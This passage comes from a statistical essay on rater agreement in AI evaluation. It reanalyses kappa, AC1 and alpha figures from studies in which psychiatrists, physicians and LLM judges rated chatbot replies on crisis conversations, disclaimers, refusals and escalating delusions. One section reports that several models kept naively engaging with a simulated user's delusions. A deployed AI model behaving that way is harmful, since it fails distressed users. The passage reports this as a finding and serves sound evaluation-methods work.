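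The language question has the highest raw agreement and the lowest Cohen's kappa (0.17 in the paper's text, 0.16 in its table). The published figures are precise enough to reconstruct how the experts' ratings split. Of the 600 ratings, 99.3% were "yes", so four were "no". Of the 600 pairs of ratings, 1%, or six, disagreed. Each split trial contributes two disagreeing pairs, so the experts split on three trials. For four "no" ratings to produce three split trials, two experts must have said "no" on one trial and a single expert on each of the other two.

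The published average Cohen's kappa is possible only if one expert never said "no" and the other two both said "no" on one trial. Those two have a kappa of about 0.49, and the third expert's kappa with each of them is exactly 0. The average is 0.165, which would explain why the paper rounds it up in one place and down in another.

The experts, all native speakers of Chinese, differed on three responses, perhaps through slips or because a response mixed Chinese and English. Yang and colleagues are right that the kappa of 0.17 is misleading, since taken at face value it would mean that the experts could hardly tell the two languages apart. The AC1 of 0.99 is no better as evidence of skill, because shuffled ratings would also give 0.99. The ratings show that the models rarely switched languages, but they are almost no evidence of how well the experts recognize a switch. This hardly matters here,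 because switches are easy to recognize and the study's main findings don't depend on recognizing them.

### High kappas at extreme base rates

Kappa can be high even when one answer is rare. On the refusal question, only 5.2% of ratings were "yes", almost the same as the share of disclaimer criteria that the clinicians marked as met. Yet Fleiss' kappa was 0.73 for refusals and 0.27 for disclaimers.

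| | Refusals | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the rarer verdict | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Raw agreement | 0.973 | 0.928 |
| AC1 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Agreement on the rarer verdict | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Raw agreement and AC1 differ by about five points, which many readers would ignore. But an expert who saw a refusal could expect a colleague to agree about three times in four, while a clinician who saw a disclaimer could expect agreement less than one time in three.

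Rein and colleagues write that, when nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa "collapses toward zero regardless of how well raters actually agree". The refusal ratings are a counterexample, because the experts agreed closely enough for a high kappa despite the extreme base rate. Refusals are easier to spot than most things experts rate. The result also rests on few cases, because the experts split on eight trials and unanimously saw a refusal in only five to seven.

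A milder skew had less effect on the agreement statistics when ten German physicians judged whether language models had answered clinical questions correctly. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* calculated agreement separately for each of the five models, using 200 questions that all ten physicians rated. The gap between raw agreement and kappa was widest for two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, which answered correctly only 13.6% and 16.6% of the time, less often than the larger Gemma 3 27B.

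| Model that answered | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval for kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.891 | 0.618 | 0.514 to 0.711 | 0.599 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.829 | 0.656 | 0.595 to 0.713 | 0.642 |

The physicians agreed more often about the small Gemma model but had a lower kappa. They may have judged both models' answers equally well, since the intervals overlap almost entirely. The interval for the small model is much wider because it gave so few correct answers. When one physician accepted an answer from the small model, another did too about 66% of the time, estimated as before. This is far higher than the clinicians' rate for moralization or disclaimers, though correct answers were also more common than either of those rare verdicts.

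Reporting the five models separately also avoids the inflation that comes from pooling. The physicians' mean kappa of 0.612 is not raised by their agreement that some models were better than others. It therefore reflects stronger agreement about individual answers than the pooled 0.640 in the study of crisis conversations does about individual criteria.

### Do the LLM judges agree better than the clinicians?

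Rein and colleagues used the clinicians' verdicts to choose a panel of LLM judges. They tried all 455 possible trios from 15 candidate models and picked Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose majority verdict had the highest kappa with the clinicians. That kappa averaged 0.732, compared with 0.640 between the clinicians themselves. The AC1 values were 0.780 and 0.690, and the researchers conclude that the judges' higher agreement with the clinicians doesn't depend on the choice of coefficient.

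This result depends on comparing a majority of three with a single person. A majority vote cancels some individual mistakes, so three clinicians voting together would also agree better with a fourth clinician than individual clinicians do with one another. How much better depends on the kind of mistakes they make. If each clinician made independent mistakes at the same rate on every item, the kappa between the majority and a fourth clinician would be about 0.76. If all the disagreement came from ambiguous items on which every clinician chose at random, voting would not help and kappa would stay at 0.64. The judges' 0.732 lies between these values, so it doesn't show that they would outperform a panel of three clinicians. The paper acknowledges this and treats the comparison as a diagnostic.

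The German physicians show the same effect in real data. Their kappas with one another averaged 0.612, but comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine gave 0.709. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* uses the higher figure as its standard for LLM judges. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the consensus of all ten physicians. This roughly matches the appropriate figure of 0.709, but the model would have appeared to beat the physicians if compared with 0.612.

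Pooling also raised the crisis judges' kappa, which fell from 0.732 to 0.672 when Rein and colleagues left out the disclaimer criteria. It fell even though the judges' kappa on disclaimers alone was only 0.554, because disclaimers are the only dimension in which nearly every verdict is "not met". Including them makes the whole set of verdicts more varied, which lowers chance agreement.

The same change moved the chosen trio from first to 14th of the 455, so the paper describes it as one of many nearly equivalent panels. A second trio that shared no judges with the first ranked the 25 models almost identically, which is more reassuring than a small difference in kappa.

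A high kappa can also reflect instructions that the judges and clinicians shared. For conversations with several turns, the clinicians were told to grade the final reply. The judges' kappa with the clinicians' majority was 0.810 when the judges scored only the final reply and 0.612 when they gave credit for anything in the conversation. Rein and colleagues rightly treat this gap as a check that the judges followed the same rule as the clinicians, not as evidence that the rule is the best one.

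### When the ratings barely vary

Alpha can be negative for the items raters agree on most. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one per simulated day. In the messages, a user drifts from worrying about online tracking to believing that the chatbot is his secret ally. Four trained psychology students rated each reply from 1 (naive engagement with the user's ideas) to 4 (a stable clinical view of his condition).

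Over all 449 replies, alpha was 0.761. For individual models it ranged from 0.84 to slightly negative values for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel's median rating for these four was 1 on every day. Sterna and colleagues attribute the negative values to the near absence of variation and say that the raters agreed on these models more than on any others.

Individual ratings must have varied a little, because alpha would otherwise be undefined. If the four raters gave one of these models 120 ratings, all 1s except two 2s on different days, raw agreement would be 0.97 and alpha would be −0.01, which fits the explanation.

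A less harmless explanation is also possible, because a median of exactly 1 requires only that three of the four raters chose 1. If the fourth had chosen 2 every day, the median would be the same, but raw agreement would be 0.50 and alpha −0.32. Across the study, one rater's scores averaged 2.47, while the others' averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Raw agreement for each model would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report it. Its conclusion that these four models never recognized the user's condition holds either way, since at least three of the four raters gave the lowest score every day.

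Unlike in the crisis benchmark, the pooled coefficient is the relevant one here, because the study was designed to compare models and to find when each one changed its approach. The raters therefore needed to detect differences between models and between days.

### When every rating is the same

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders scored 11 tests of AI systems on eight dimensions, from 0 for absent to 2 for explicitly measured. The coders agreed on 92% of the 88 scores, with a kappa of 0.85. All 11 tests scored 0 on verification support, meaning that none of them measured how well a system helps users check its answers.

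If both coders gave 0 all 11 times, kappa for that dimension is undefined. Entering 0.00 in the table would make complete agreement look like chance agreement. "Undefined, 11 of 11 identical" is correct and shows why there is no coefficient. The same applies when both coders put all 14 items in one category.

Complete agreement on 11 items is limited evidence. Two coders who disagree on 24% of such items would have a 5% chance of matching on all 11. The overall kappa of 0.85 cannot make up for the small sample, because it pools dimensions with very different scores. Kappa was 0.577 on the handling of unclear requests, the one dimension the paper singles out as difficult.

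It matters more whether the coders would have recognized verification support if a test had measured it. In another part of Vishwarupe and colleagues' study, the same coders scored 180 AI conversations. When a prompt asked one model to help users check its answers, its average score for verification support rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. The coders could evidently see the difference in a conversation, but finding verification support in a description of a test is a different task.

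Uniform ratings can themselves be a finding. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* said in advance that some of its seven dimensions might hardly vary, and that this would be treated as a diagnosis of the field. Its documentation scale is an example, since nearly all the models it reviewed have instructions only in English. If two raters keep giving the lowest score for language support, their ratings are good evidence that such support is missing, but no evidence of whether they would agree on how to score a model that had it.

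## Telling real disagreement from a skewed distribution

A skewed distribution explains many low coefficients, but sometimes experts really do disagree. Three psychiatrists who rated chatbots' mental health advice clearly disagreed on one of their eight scales. On the other seven, it is harder to tell how much of the low agreement comes from the raters and how much from the responses.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

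In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked whether expert ratings are consistent enough to train and test AI systems. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

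Three certified psychiatrists scored the 360 responses on eight five-point scales, with 5 always the best score. They did not know which model had written each response. They had practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes beforehand, and the researchers interviewed each of them afterwards.

| Scale | A's average | B's average | C's average | ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
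| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
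| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Over all eight scales together, the ICC for one rater was 0.269, with an interval of 0.245 to 0.293. Even this slightly overstates the agreement because, like the pooled kappa in DistressBench, it also counts agreement that some scales get higher scores than others. The eight separate ICCs average only 0.21.

### What restricted range can explain

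The kappa paradox requires raters who mostly match because they favor the same category. On boundaries, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while A gave only 3s, 4s and 5s, so they matched on at most 28 responses (8%). C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A scored 4.

Alpha is also too far below zero to result from a ceiling effect. If three raters use two categories and 95% of their ratings fall in one of them, alpha cannot go below about −0.05. To reach −0.20, they would have to split on half of the items. The interval for boundaries, −0.244 to −0.160, also excludes zero. *The emotions that we perceive in music* (2019) attributes a negative alpha to sampling error or systematic disagreement, and with 360 responses, sampling error is very unlikely.

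The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, with an interval of 0.051 to 0.123, so the psychiatrists agreed a little about which responses were better. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, "others systematically scored low", which could wrongly suggest that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders. A negative alpha doesn't require that. If two raters gave every response a 4 and a third gave every response a 2, alpha would be −0.50 even though no rater had ranked any response above another.

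The raters differed mainly in strictness. The published averages and counts imply that this difference accounts for about two-thirds of the total variance in the boundaries scores, unless B's scores were unusually scattered. Without it, the ICC would rise from 0.09 to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still low.

Restricted range is a more plausible explanation for the low alphas on the two harm scales. C's average of 4.78 for likelihood of harm is possible only if at least 78% of C's scores were 5s. The four models may seldom have given dangerous advice, in which case an alpha near zero is little evidence of whether the psychiatrists would recognize it. But restricted range can't be the whole explanation, because B's scores averaged 0.8 points below C's on both scales. The share of exact matches on each scale would help show how much the raters disagreed, but the paper reports it only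 for all eight scales combined, as between 32% and 38% for each pair of raters.

Restricted range probably does explain one other low figure, psychiatrist C's correlation of 0.05 between empathy and boundaries scores. C's boundaries scores were almost all the same, so they could hardly have correlated with anything. The correlation was 0.40 for A and 0.90 for B, and Jafari and colleagues instead take the differences between the three psychiatrists as evidence of fundamentally different ways of thinking about the scales.

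### Was disagreement greatest where the stakes were highest?

The study compared topics using the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the three raters' scores from their mean. This deviation is 0.44 if two raters match and the third is one point away, and 0.67 if they give a 3, a 4 and a 5. Its average over all eight scales was 0.598 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD.

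Jafari and colleagues conclude that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists most. In their table, however, disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations, at 0.602, and the same for delusions as for self-harm, at 0.564. The gap between suicide and ADHD is 0.137 points, with an interval of 0.024 to 0.256 and a p-value of 0.022. If the researchers chose this pair after seeing the ranking, that p-value is too small. Disagreement also didn't rise steadily with the severity of the user's problem. It was 0.512 for low severity, 0.497 for moderate and 0.552 for high.

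The extreme cases are more convincing, since suicide and self-harm made up a fifth of the responses but seven of the ten with the most disagreement. Still, measured disagreement shrinks when scores are near the maximum of 5, because raters have less room to differ. If the models handled ADHD well, the psychiatrists would have appeared to agree more on it for that reason alone. The average score for each topic would show whether that happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

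### Clinical frameworks or an unclear rubric?

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. A's first question about any response was "could this hurt someone?" B worried about safe answers "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot had "reminded the user that they were AI. And not a professional", while A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

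Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies that calibration could not reconcile. The interviews fit the boundaries scores very well. C's stated rule would produce this long run of 2s if the models rarely gave disclaimers, and C was surprised by how rarely they did.

The harm scores fit the interviews less well. The paper's results section says C saw the responses as the most dangerous, which assumes that higher harm scores mean more harm. But the rubric defines a 5 as "no foreseeable harm", so C saw them as the least dangerous. B saw the most danger, not the "safety-first" A. The interviews could still be consistent with this, perhaps because B counted a discouraging answer as harmful, but an explanation that could fit either result is weak evidence.

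The rubric may also have caused some of the disagreement. Its description of a 2 on boundaries begins with "No disclaimer" and adds overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a referral when one is needed. A response that refers the user to a doctor without saying it comes from an AI fits neither description. C followed the disclaimer wording fairly literally, while A gave credit for the referral. Asking about the disclaimer and the referral separately would probably have produced much more agreement.

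Studies with narrower questions support this. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The form's rules specify, for example, that failing to disclose AI status is suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, and alpha was 0.77. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same benchmark, attributes agreement between clinicians and LLM judges partly to narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them. Psychosis was among the most divisive topics for the three psychiatrists, yet *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports substantial agreement on specific criteria for it, even among raters who were not clinical experts.

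*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) therefore overstates the domain's role when it sums up the psychiatrists' results as "highest-stakes domain, most disagreement". The comparison with Bentley and colleagues is imperfect, however, because their clinicians all worked for one company and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Their ratings were also spread over four categories, none with more than 34% of the total, which raises alpha. Finally, the rule about AI status dictates an answer to the question that divided A and C, and clinicians can apply such a rule consistently without thinking it is right.

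### Six checks

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few simple checks that any study can make.

| Check | Result that suggests skew | Result that suggests real disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Category counts for each rater | All favor the same category | They favor different categories |
| Specific agreement on the rare category | Well above the base rate, or too few cases to tell | Close to the base rate, with plenty of cases |
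| Average rating of each rater | Nearly equal | Clearly different |
| Size of disagreements in scale points | Rare and small | Common or large |
| Agreement on items chosen to vary widely | Much higher | Still low |
| Second rating by the same rater | Nearly always the same, though kappa is low here too | Closer to the rater's own first rating than to colleagues' ratings |

A low kappa can reflect both a skewed distribution and real disagreement. In Çetin and Danış (2026), *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, three emergency physicians used the same checklist to decide whether each of 117 patients had needed a urinary catheter. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 and AC1 was 0.79. Most catheters were justified, which can lower kappa, but the physicians also differed widely in how many they found unjustified (1, 10 and 30).

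The stricter physicians' lists contained everyone on the more lenient physicians' lists. Given totals of 1, 10 and 30, kappa was as high as it could be, so the physicians may have had doubts about much the same patients but used different thresholds for calling a catheter unjustified. A hospital that reported the share of unjustified catheters would get 0.9% or 25.6% depending on which physician it asked, and the AC1 of 0.79 does not reveal this difference.

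Counts for each checklist item showed that part of the difference came from neurogenic bladder (loss of bladder control through nerve damage). One physician accepted it as a reason for 44 patients, while another never did. When Çetin and Danış replaced the first physician's answers on that item with the senior physician's, the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank from 30-fold to sixfold.

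Comparing raters' averages can also identify a single unusual rater. In a hypothetical example from Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix's *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025), five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Four call between six and nine recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 12 abnormal. Leaving out the fifth raises kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. Equal averages are much weaker evidence, since even the raters in the 90/5/5/0 table had them.

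Specific agreement is most useful for rare findings. In *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, average agreement was 0.97 on the absence of a finding and 0.25 on its presence. These figures imply that clinicians reported a finding about 4% of the time. When one clinician reported a finding, a colleague also reported it only about 25% of the time, though this is still far more often than the 4% expected by chance.

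If the items were too similar, the study could have added some that differed more, such as a few deliberately dangerous responses and a few that experts had written with care. Close agreement on those would show that the psychiatrists can recognize large differences in quality, and that the ICCs were low partly because the original items had few such differences. The wider range would also raise the ICC, so a study should report results for the original and added items separately.

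### Rating the same items twice

None of the first five checks can separate a stable difference of opinion from inconsistent scoring. This hardly matters for boundaries, because nobody gives the same score to 92% of responses by accident. It matters a great deal for active listening, where the psychiatrists' averages differed by at most 0.40 points and removing that difference would barely change the ICC of 0.30. The remaining disagreement could come from different clinical philosophies, or from psychiatrists who would score the same response differently a month later. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that each psychiatrist rated each response only once. Their conclusion that the disagreement is "systematic rather than random" is therefore much better supported for boundaries than for most of the other scales.

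*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.67 between different people's judgments of the same ambiguous images. When people rated images again after five months, their new judgments had a correlation of 0.79 with their earlier ones. Two people with identical views would also reach only about 0.79, so the second ratings show that much of the apparent disagreement was inconsistency within each person.

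Raters can also review their own reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained each answer. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they checked their own answers and explanations, and to 0.69 after they checked one another's. The researchers had chosen pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, and they did not expect or want full agreement.

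If a second rating is impossible, a rougher test is whether a computer model can learn to predict an expert's labels. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model on each of 11 intensive care consultants' severity ratings of the same 60 cases. The models reproduced their own consultant's ratings with accuracy scores (F1) of 0.50 to 0.77. A high score suggests that the consultant followed a consistent rule, but a low score could mean either that the consultant was inconsistent or that 60 cases were too few for the model to learn a subtle rule.

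### What discussion and majority votes hide

Sterna and colleagues asked their four raters to flag replies in which a chatbot told the user to stop the conversation and seek professional help. Alpha was 0.17, and individual raters flagged between 6% and 38% of replies, so they evidently understood the instruction differently. The researchers then wrote separate definitions for recommending professional help and for recommending less contact with the chatbot. On a sample of the flagged replies, two coders agreed 84% of the time for the first definition (kappa 0.68) and 95% for the second (kappa 0.90). These coefficients may be higher partly because about half of the replies in the sample met each definition.

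If raters discuss each item until they agree, their final labels match perfectly whether one of them noticed a mistake or gave way to a senior colleague. Jafari and colleagues similarly argue that agreement after long calibration sessions may reflect conformity. Keeping the independent ratings from before the discussion avoids this problem.

A majority vote hides disagreement in a different way. Bentley and colleagues combined their clinicians' ratings into 450 consensus labels, of which 336 were unanimous and 113 came from a two-to-one vote. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The published percentages imply that this happened on about 32 labels, or 7%. The paper reports these splits, but the consensus labels alone don't show that a clinician considered some of the approved behavior dangerous.

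With three raters, the majority can also depend on who happens to be on the panel. Suppose a third of all psychiatrists share C's view of disclaimers. They would be the majority on 26% of randomly chosen panels of three, and those panels would fail nearly every response that the others passed. The outvoted rater may also be the better judge. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that members of a group targeted by hate speech often disagree with the majority of annotators and may have relevant experience the others lack. In Sylolypavan and colleagues' study, models trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants were consistently worse than the best alternative, usually a vote among only those consultants whose ratings a model could learn.

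Averaging has a different weakness, which is that it can hide opposite verdicts. On boundaries, the three psychiatrists' scores averaged 3.16. The rubric describes a 3 as a partial disclaimer in a response that is still mildly over-directive, which was neither A's nor C's usual verdict. The average is therefore misleading when someone has to decide whether a response is good enough, since A and C would give opposite answers. A constant difference in strictness does little harm when the question is only which model did better. Sterna and colleagues had one lenient rater whose weighted kappa with the others was about 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three, and using the median largely removed his influence.

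### When the disagreement is the finding

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear instructions, from disagreement that arises because the task calls on people's own beliefs and experience. Researchers should fix the noise and keep this kind of disagreement. Before treating a disagreement as a finding, they should rule out noise by checking that the raters understood the question in the same way, that their ratings are stable, and that better information would not be enough to settle the matter.

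The boundaries scale meets the second condition but not clearly the first, because the rubric combined disclaimers with referrals. Still, the interviews raised a real question about whether a chatbot must tell a distressed user that it is not a professional. More ratings can't answer that question; a developer or regulator has to choose a rule. For that choice, knowing that two psychiatrists would accept a response and one would not, because it lacks a disclaimer, is far more useful than a score of 3.16.

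On other scales, raters might disagree for a simpler reason. B pointed out that they have to imagine who is receiving the advice and may imagine different people, so a short description of the user might remove much of the disagreement. If what remains is mostly random error, averaging the scores is the right response. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the active listening scores of ten psychiatrists would raise reliability from 0.30 for a single rater to about 0.81.

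Larger panels are useful even when the disagreement is about values, because three people can't show how common each view is. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that discards careless annotations but preserves consistent differences between groups of annotators. It needs information about the annotators' backgrounds and enough people in each group. With only one psychiatrist for each supposed framework, nobody can tell whether C's judgments reflect a school of thought or are particular to C.

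Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical framework before they start rating. This would also test the study's main explanation, which so far rests on interviews conducted after the ratings. If psychiatrists who say in advance that a chatbot must always identify itself then give low boundaries scores, and the others do not, the case that clinical frameworks explain the disagreement would be much stronger.

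## How studies choose coefficients and use them to validate LLM judges

Many studies use a small expert panel to check an LLM judge, which then rates thousands of outputs that no expert reads. Trust in those later ratings therefore depends on an agreement figure calculated from a few hundred. That figure depends on several choices that researchers often leave unexplained, and the usual test for a judge is easier to pass when the experts disagree with one another.

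### Five names for one number

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveys 24 papers on LLM judges. Eleven mainly concern graded scores, seven concern choices between two answers, and only three concern yes-or-no verdicts. Papers with graded scores tend to report correlations, often several at once. The others tend to report accuracy, win rates, kappa or F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes it finds. The papers treated ties, refusals and "cannot assess" answers in different ways and almost never presented their approach as a deliberate choice.

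Five popular statistics have the same value on yes-or-no ratings. Suppose a human and a judge both pass *a* items and both fail *d* items, while only the human passes *b* items and only the judge passes *c* items.

- Pearson's correlation between the two sets of verdicts is (ad − bc) divided by the square root of the product of the four totals. Statisticians also call this the phi coefficient, and machine learning researchers call it the Matthews correlation coefficient.
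- Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. With only two possible values, all the fails share one rank and all the passes share another, so ranking merely relabels them and the correlation stays the same.
- Kendall's tau-b compares items two at a time. The human and the judge order ad pairs the same way and bc pairs the opposite way, and the correction for ties supplies the same denominator as before.

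A paper that reports Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations for yes-or-no verdicts therefore provides only one piece of evidence. The survey found no clear case of this mistake. The papers it found with several correlations mostly used graded scores, for which the statistics do differ.

Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of two, but is lower when the human and the judge have different pass rates. If both pass 40 items, only the human passes 10, only the judge passes 20 and both fail 30, then the human passes 50 items and the judge passes 60. Phi is 0.408 and kappa is 0.400. This ten-point difference in pass rates produces a gap of only 0.008 between the coefficients, so comparing the pass rates directly is much easier than using the gap to measure how far they differ, as Rao and Callison-Burch do. Swapping the 10 and the 20 would turn a lenient judge into a strict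 one without changing accuracy, F1, kappa or phi, which is why they ask for the full table of counts.

### Abstentions and pooled criteria

A judge may answer that it can't assess a criterion. Researchers can drop those items, count them as fails or keep "cannot assess" as a third category. Rao and Callison-Burch apply all three treatments to an example with 100 items, in which the human and the judge each abstain on 20 and both abstain on ten of the same items. The three kappas are fairly close in that example, but they can differ more. The last column below is for a judge that matches the human on 60 easy items and abstains on the other 40, where the human passes half of each group.

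| Treatment of abstentions | What kappa measures | Paper's example | Judge that avoids hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | Agreement where both gave a verdict | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Count as a fail | Agreement on which items pass | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Third category | Agreement on verdicts and on what can't be assessed | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Dropping the abstentions makes this judge look perfect, although it gives no verdict on 40% of the items. A kappa calculated this way means little unless the paper also reports how many items remain.

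Pooling criteria can also raise kappa, as it did for the clinicians in DistressBench. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with an easy criterion that 80% of responses meet and a hard one that 5% meet. Kappa is 0.9 on the easy criterion and 0.2 on the hard one. The average is 0.55, but they say the pooled kappa would be near 0.85 because the easy criterion dominates it. If the human and the judge have equal pass rates on each criterion, the pooled kappa is 0.89, and much of the increase comes from the gap between the 80% and 5% pass rates. With those pass rates, the pooled kappa would be 0.58 even if kappa were zero on both criteria.

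### An eleven-point checklist

The paper ends with a checklist for reporting agreement:

1. Name the type of rating (yes or no, a choice between two answers, an ordered scale, a continuous score, or categories that include abstention).
2. For yes-or-no ratings, give only one of the five equivalent correlations.
3. Give accuracy together with a measure such as kappa that depends on the base rates.
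4. Publish the table of counts, or at least precision and recall.
5. Mark a coefficient "not applicable" when one side gave every item the same rating, and give the counts.
6. State how every figure treats abstentions, ties and invalid answers.
7. Report how often each of these occurs.
8. If the analysis drops abstentions, report the share of items that remain.
9. With three or more categories, state how much each kind of disagreement counts.
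10. State whether the figure pools all criteria, averages them or uses one verdict per response.
11. For a panel of judges, choose one agreement coefficient and publish each judge's table of counts.

Most of the checklist requires no extra data, because any validation already produces the counts. Item 11 follows partly from the fact that alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly identical. The checklist assumes that the human ratings are reliable, which Rao and Callison-Burch admit is doubtful for subjective tasks. It has no item on how well the experts agreed with one another, or on whether the researchers chose their coefficient before seeing the ratings.

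### Three ways to report skewed ratings

Three papers from 2026 had annotators who approved nearly everything, or probably did, and each reported agreement differently.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a medical benchmark built from cases on online forums, with machine-written criteria for grading the answers. Two physicians checked 50 cases and 292 criteria. The paper reports each physician's approval rate and AC1, and calls an AC1 above 0.8 "almost perfect", citing the labels that Landis and Koch devised for kappa.

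One physician approved every patient narrative and the other approved 97.95%. These rates imply a kappa of 0, although AC1 is 0.98. No share of 50 cases equals 97.95%, but 286 of 292 does. The study may have counted each case once per criterion, in which case all the rejections could come from a single case. For the medical advice, the AC1 of 0.957 is about as low as the two approval rates allow, so the physicians evidently never rejected the same advice.

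One physician approved 95.9% of the criteria and the other 91.1%, so they rejected 12 and 26. The AC1 of 0.891 implies that both rejected about five of the same criteria, which gives a kappa of 0.22. When one physician rejected a criterion, the other also rejected it only about 26% of the time. Yan and colleagues are right that most of the criteria are sound, but the approval rates show this without AC1. The physicians' judgments would have been much less useful for deciding which criteria to remove.

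*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models give different salary and pricing advice to Indians of different castes, religions and regions. Two bilingual speakers checked the prompts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, for fluency, naturalness and fidelity to the English versions. The paper reports a PABAK of 0.97 to 1.00 and calls this "almost-perfect", which is again a label meant for kappa.

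If these were yes-or-no ratings, a reader can recover raw agreement of 98.5% to 100% from PABAK, but not the base rate. At 98.5% agreement, kappa would be 0.97 if half the prompts were bad, and about −0.01 if every rejection was disputed. The second case is more likely, since a native speaker wrote the Hinglish. The missing base rate matters little here because the check was simple and the speakers discussed their disagreements, but the same PABAK would be poor evidence for a difficult clinical judgment.

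Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find and summarize Reddit posts about harm from AI. Two annotators checked samples of its output. The paper reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1, and attributes the low kappas to the kappa paradox. Readers can reconstruct the table of counts from these three figures and the sample size.

Two annotators judged whether 100 summaries were faithful to the posts, with raw agreement of 0.92, a kappa of 0.292 and an AC1 of 0.910. These figures fit only one set of counts, in which both annotators accepted 90 summaries, both rejected two, and one annotator alone rejected five and the other three. After discussion, they judged seven summaries unfaithful, but both had independently rejected at most two of those. A single annotator would have missed several errors, which the high AC1 does not show. When the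 annotators judged completeness, both accepted 92 summaries, both rejected one, and one annotator alone rejected five and the other two.

| Study and ratings | Figures published | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, criteria | Approval rates, AC1 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Nair and colleagues, prompts | PABAK | 0.985 to 1.00 | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
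| Rowe and colleagues, faithfulness | Raw agreement, kappa, AC1 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Rowe and colleagues' explanation of their low kappas is only partly right. Kappa was exactly 0 for what each author hoped to achieve by posting, because one annotator accepted all 12 of the model's labels while the other rejected three. That looks more like a difference in strictness than a quirk of the formula. Their claim of "consistently strong reliability" is also too generous, since AC1 was as low as 0.57 on one feature. But the paper reports all three measures, so readers can check this themselves.

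### Choosing a coefficient after seeing the ratings

For the faithfulness of those summaries, a researcher could report raw agreement of 0.92, an AC1 of 0.91, a PABAK of 0.84 or a kappa of 0.29. On the Landis and Koch scale, the AC1 and PABAK values are "almost perfect" and the kappa is "fair". Each of these statistics has published defenders, so a researcher can easily pick the highest value in good faith after seeing the results.

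The bias comes from treating low and high kappa values differently. Researchers often replace a low kappa with AC1, but few would discard a high kappa because the ratings were skewed. Suppose a study reports kappa when it is above 0.60 and AC1 otherwise. If each expert passes at least 92% of the items, AC1 stays above 0.81, so the study will report good agreement even if the experts never fail the same item.

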